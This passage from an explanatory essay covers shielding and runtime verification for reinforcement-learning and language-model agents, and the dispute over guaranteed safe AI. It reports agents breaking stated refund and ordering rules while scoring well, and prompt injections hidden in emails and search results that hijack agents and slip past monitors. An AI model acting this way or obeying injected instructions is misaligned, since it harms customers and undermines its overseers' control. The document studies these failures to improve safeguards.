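If the intervals contain all the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the safety guarantee also holds with 95% confidence. The remaining 5% is the chance that the original samples were misleading, in which case there is no guarantee. Unlike a 5% risk per day, this chance does not grow with the length of the run.

The estimates also depend on what the designer knows or can sample:

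- The simulator must be able to start from any state and must have the same safety-relevant probabilities as the real environment.
- The designer must know which transitions are possible or have a lower bound on the nonzero probabilities. Otherwise no number of harmless trials can rule out a rare fall, as explained earlier.
- The part of the environment that matters for safety must have finitely many states, although the full environment may be infinite.

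The sampling happens before the shield exists and includes unsafe actions, so it is suitable for a simulator but not for the real robot.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their robust shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and *Pac-Man*. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state and compared the robust shields with one that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. Agents using that shield often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit with a small or moderate number of samples. Agents using the robust shields stayed within the limit, and as the data grew, their rewards approached those earned with a shield that used the true probabilities. With too few samples, the probability intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed.

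The case for the robust shields rests mainly on the proof, because the measured safety rates are weak evidence on their own. Each evaluation used 15 episodes and was repeated for three random seeds, and even 45 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of 6%.

### Learning the model while the agent acts

Some owners have no simulator that can start from any state, so the robot has to collect the data while it works. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities.

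The agent learns with tabular Q-learning while a program counts the observed transitions. Every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the transition probabilities and computes a new shield. By default, this shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability, under the worst transition probabilities in the current estimate. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the safest action and any others within one percentage point of it.

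A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. If the robot has never tried an aisle, the aisle's estimated risk is high, so the shield blocks it and the estimate never improves. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield and pick any action at a random 5% of steps. In two of the five test environments, restricting this exploration to actions the shield permitted kept the agent from finding better routes.

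The method provides no formal safety guarantee during learning, for four reasons. An episode of 100 steps contains five unshielded choices on average. Before the first update, the shield has no data and mostly relies on its fallback. The default estimates use intervals that adapt quickly but have no confidence level. The shield also does not account for risks taken earlier in the run, so permitted risks can add up, as they do with a δ-shield.

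In most environments, agents with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as agents with a shield computed from the true probabilities. Agents without a shield were generally less safe, even when violations carried large penalties.

The 5% threshold also does not limit a final policy's overall risk. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, even though each episode lasted only 20 steps and the shield looked 100 steps ahead. The researchers attribute this to the intervals. The agent explored one imperfect route early, so that route's estimated risk was relatively precise, while a safer but less familiar route still had a higher worst-case estimate.

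The choice of horizon had an even larger effect in some environments. In *crossroads*, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. In *gravity*, it collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The table shows the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy.

| Shield horizon | *Crossroads* | *Gravity* |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 40.1% | 47.1% |
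| 50 steps | 40.1% | 13.2% |
| 75 steps | 40.1% | 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 0% | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 0% | 1.5% |

The safety came with lower reward, as the average in *gravity* fell from 24.6 with the shortest horizon to 1.2 with the longest. Updating the shield more often did not consistently improve safety. With updates every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft task but fell from 8.2% to 0% in *gravity*. Each update also changes which actions the agent can take, so it has to adapt its policy again.

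If a risk-free policy exists and the designer knows which transitions are possible, an absolute shield used from the first step can prevent violations during learning. In the lift example, the floor plan is enough to restrict the robot to the detours. Learning whether a shortcut has a 20% or a 2% chance of a fall takes many attempts, and without a simulator the robot must make them in the real warehouse, where some will end in falls.

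## What do the guarantees assume, and can they be given for large modern agents?

The robot stays on the safe detours only if its floor plan shows every staircase. Every guarantee described so far depends on similar conditions. Someone has to establish that the model includes everything the real environment can do, that the formula expresses what the owner meant, and that the sensors report the right labels.

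### When the model is wrong

The car in the earlier example could slow by 1 metre per second each second, so it needed a gap of v²/2 metres to avoid hitting the slower car in front, where v is the difference in their speeds. At a difference of 6 metres per second, the gap is 18 metres. If the brakes wear until the car can slow by only 0.8 metres per second each second, it needs 22.5 metres. If it still starts braking at 18 metres, it hits the other car while going 2.7 metres per second faster. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover the car with worn brakes because it assumes the original braking rate.

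One remedy is a worst-case model. If the engineer assumes only that the braking rate is between 0.7 and 1, the car has to keep a gap of 25.7 metres at that speed, and the proof then covers the worn brakes too. It still doesn't cover brakes that fail completely, because no gap would be large enough. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same difficulty with sensors and actuators. A model in which they never fail is too optimistic, and one in which they may fail at any time is too pessimistic to be useful. The paper therefore recommends giving failures a probability, which someone then has to estimate.

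Another remedy is to check the assumption while the system runs. The car can measure how quickly it slows whenever it brakes, and raise an alarm if the rate falls below 0.7. This check works only when the car brakes, so if the first hard braking in a month is an emergency, the alarm comes too late. Testing the brakes lightly at the start of each trip would give an earlier warning.

After an alarm, the system needs a fallback, such as the fixed response that a probabilistic shield uses when no action is safe enough. The fallback should not rely on the assumption that has just failed. For example, braking hard is a poor fallback when the alarm concerns the brakes, as is landing when a drone has drifted over a lake.

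### When the specification or the sensors are wrong

A robot that never enters the stairwell can still park in front of it and block the fire exit. Shields won't prevent this and monitors won't report it, because the specification has no formula about keeping the exit clear.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes two partial remedies. The software translates each formula back into everyday language for a person to review, and it searches the whole set of rules for conflicts. These checks can reveal badly written or contradictory rules, but not that a rule is missing because nobody thought of it.

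A shield can also fail because of errors in perception. It can ensure that an agent never reaches a state marked "collision", but, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. In the corridor with the wet floor in cell 4, the shield blocks only the move east from cell 3, and its guarantee is certain only if the camera locates the robot correctly. If the camera places the robot in cell 2 when it is in cell 3, the shield allows the move, and the robot may slide down the stairs. If the camera makes this mistake on one pass in a million and the robot passes 200 times a day, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year is about 7%.

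If the camera is never wrong by more than one cell, the shield can block the move whenever the robot might be in cell 3, as it did for the robot without a position sensor. But this limit on the camera's error is a new assumption, and the evidence for it would normally come from testing the camera, so the proof about endless runs would depend on those test results.

### What does "billions of states" mean?

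The shielding methods that can handle billions of states use an abstract MDP containing only what matters for safety, as the model of the water tank does. For a delivery drone, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives temperature and destination as examples of features to leave out.

Even so, the number of states grows quickly. A warehouse robot with 1,000 possible cells, 4 headings and 3 speeds has 12,000 states. Each forklift that can be in any cell multiplies that number by 1,000, so adding three gives 12 trillion states.

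The size of the policy does not affect these numbers, but the computation needed to verify a network depends on its neurons and inputs. A single 100 × 100 pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible values, so no program could list them as it lists the states of an MDP.

A shield can therefore protect a policy that works from camera images, as long as it has access to the robot's current cell. In practice, a second neural network often estimates the cell from the same images, and its errors reintroduce the perception problem. Shields make large agents manageable when the safety-relevant part of their world is small and easy to describe, but they help much less when it is complicated.

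### Transformers and teams of agents

Most large modern agents are transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Marzari and colleagues give two reasons why existing verifiers struggle with them. One is the mathematics. Exact search depends on splitting a ReLU network into linear cases. A transformer instead uses attention, which gives each earlier item in its input a weight of the form

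wᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σ exp(zⱼ),

where the scores z depend on the input. It then multiplies these weights by other quantities that also depend on the input. The result is curved, so there is no set of cases in which it becomes linear. A verifier has to enclose the curves between simpler bounds, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

The other reason is that a transformer takes a history of variable length as input, so the engineer has to describe which histories can occur, not just which sensor readings. Marzari and colleagues discuss the same problem for recurrent networks, which compress their history into an internal state. An over-approximation of the possible internal states may include some that no real history could produce, and the verifier then reports faults that can never happen. Their overview of tools has one entry for transformers, which covers only single decisions and which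 they do not rate as ready for reinforcement learning.

The number of possible states also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten robots in 1,000 cells have about 10³⁰ possible arrangements. An engineer can avoid this growth by verifying each robot separately, but separate proofs may not guarantee that the whole team is safe. For example, two robots that have each been proved never to move into an occupied cell can still move into the same empty cell at the same moment. Marzari and colleagues leave open the question of when separate proofs are enough. Researchers have built shields for several agents, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that most verification problems for distributed systems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

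### Formal rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, such as requests to search a database, send an email or run a program. Developers increasingly train such agents with reinforcement learning. The agents' environment includes customers, websites and other people's software, and there is no agreed formal model of how these behave.

The methods in earlier sections combined a model of the environment with an automaton that tracks the requirement. Without the model, the automaton can still check the agent's calls one at a time and block any that break a rule. It cannot identify calls that are harmless in themselves but make a later violation unavoidable, because that requires working backwards through the environment's possible responses, as a safety game does.

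Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system of this kind called Agent-C. Developers write rules such as "identify the customer before opening an order" or "send a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card". For each call that the language model proposes, Agent-C does the following:

1. It looks up the facts that the rules mention, such as how the customer paid.
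2. It adds the call to the record of earlier calls, and asks an SMT solver whether some continuation of this record would satisfy every rule.
3. If one exists, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the language model generates another.
4. If the language model keeps failing, Agent-C replaces the call with a harmless error message.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies with the rules before a call, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. They also prove that every session that ends normally satisfies all the rules. But a session can also end in an error state with required calls still missing, so Agent-C cannot guarantee that an agent closes every file it opens.

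The proof assumes that the lookups are correct and that no other program changes the data between the lookup and the refund. If another program does change the payment details in that time, the money can go to the wrong account without contradicting the theorem.

The researchers tested Agent-C on simulated customer-service tasks, with models from 2025.

| Model | Compliance without Agent-C | Compliance with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without | Tasks completed within the rules, with |
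|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The 100% follows from the theorem if the formal rules match the written policy. The rise in completed tasks is only a measurement and might not occur with another model or set of tasks. The written policy alone was not enough. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the refund rule in its instructions but still tried to send the money to a different account when the customer insisted.

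Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, separates what the agent must do from what it may assume. A rule might require the agent to keep refunds within an authorised limit, on the assumption that another service supplies a valid authorisation. If the authorisation is invalid, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. The car needed the same kind of runtime check for its brakes.

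ContrAgent relies on each session eventually ending. While a session is running, its record cannot violate the rule "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation", because the confirmation could still come. When the session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any missing confirmation and records a failure if the agent still does not send it. The researchers prove that, for safety rules whose assumptions hold, checking a session live gives the same verdict as checking its complete record. In practice, the live checker uses a faster method that never reports a false violation but may report a real one later than it could first be detected.

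They tested ContrAgent on customer-service procedures in seven areas, such as banking and healthcare, with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

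ContrAgent's results were less favourable on 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken the procedures, where its rules caught about 75% of the runs. Xiao and colleagues tested whether it had misread what happened in the others by correcting the most influential fact in every record, but the share caught rose by only 0.3 percentage points. They attribute the remaining quarter to gaps in the rules, which means the specification was incomplete even for written procedures in a benchmark.

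Rules about tool calls also miss harm that involves no forbidden call. In one benchmark, attackers hide instructions in emails and search results to hijack an agent. When the researchers replayed recorded runs from 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and others affected the text of its reply. Because the runs were recorded, the researchers could not see how an agent would have reacted to being blocked. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also uses recorded runs to measure how well an existing temporal-logic monitor detects harmful sequences of calls that look ordinary individually.

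Agents here also score highly while breaking rules, as in the Atari games. Another benchmark checks only whether the agent leaves a customer database in the right final state. Xiao and colleagues found that in 46% of its successful telecom runs, the model o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage, although the policy required it to look first. An agent trained only on that score would have no incentive to follow this rule.

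### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee can be a proof that the system meets the specification, or a sound upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The world model can be incomplete, but it must cover every future effect that matters for the specification. Where feasible, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few, like the wide range of braking rates. A shield is a small example of this approach.

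Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects to the proposal, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that the difficult work is connecting the symbols to the world. In one of its examples, engineers formally verified that software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If verification removed all of that risk, the failure rate would fall only from about 50% to about 40%.

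Dickson considers an adequate model out of reach for the most serious threats. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would need to predict its effect on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a suitable model, someone would have to measure the body's starting state in enough detail. A user who received a valid proof would also have to confirm that the machine on their desk, or the chatbot they connect to, is the one the proof describes.

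One reader replied to Dickson that the proposals address narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can produce certain known pathogens. Answering that question requires much less biology, because the machine only has to compare each order with a list. But a proof that it never makes anything on the list gives no protection against a new pathogen. A proof that it never makes anything harmful would, but that would again require modelling the human body.

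The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether any properties are narrow enough to model yet broad enough to prevent the harm in question. For the car, it is enough to model the gap and the two speeds, with a margin for worn brakes. For a chatbot that must not mislead people, Dickson points out that even the definition of "misleading" is unclear, since a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

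The two sides also disagree about what counts as a guarantee. Dickson accepts that formal models can produce useful estimates of failure rates, but does not regard these as guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues count a sound upper bound on the probability of failure as one. Such a bound is only as good as the world model used to derive it, so allowing probabilities does not answer the main objection. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a middle position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supporting formal verification as one approach among several but arguing that many papers substantially overclaim.

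### Which side do cheap proofs help?

Since that exchange, the verifier has become much easier to use, because AI can now write the proofs. Language models suit this work because a small, trusted program checks every proof and rejects any invalid one, so a model's mistakes waste time but do not produce false theorems (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025). Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude, working largely by itself, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which is 13 million lines long.

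In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applied the same ability to ordinary software. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input below 64 megabytes. They hold in a model of one type of processor running Linux.

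These results weaken Dickson's prediction that AI would give major help with verification against serious AI threats only once it was superintelligent, if at all. AI systems can now easily find and exploit software bugs, so insecure code is a serious threat, and Anthropic's proofs address it directly. In this area, easily produced proofs support the case for guaranteed safe AI.

However, both projects had unusually simple specifications. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and needs no model of the world. "The program does not crash" is almost as short, the test programs already existed, and people designed the processor to follow written rules. Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with the proofs, but thought the main difficulty was modelling and specification.

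People who work in verification report the same shift. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the field but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

For reinforcement learning, AI could probably help most with the parts that people still design by hand, such as the rules for when a car must brake or the shapes that enclose its reachable states. It could suggest thousands of candidate invariants and certificates, and a checker would reject the invalid ones. AI could also suggest possibilities that a designer had left out of the model, but no proof checker can confirm that the model then covers every possibility.

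Large networks also remain hard to verify even when proofs are easy to produce. One workaround is to replace the network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes an automated method that analyses a trained network and writes a Python program for the algorithm it has learned, which can then be formally proved correct for all inputs. His example is a network that adds numbers, where the specification is addition. For a language-model agent, someone would first have to specify what the correct program should do.
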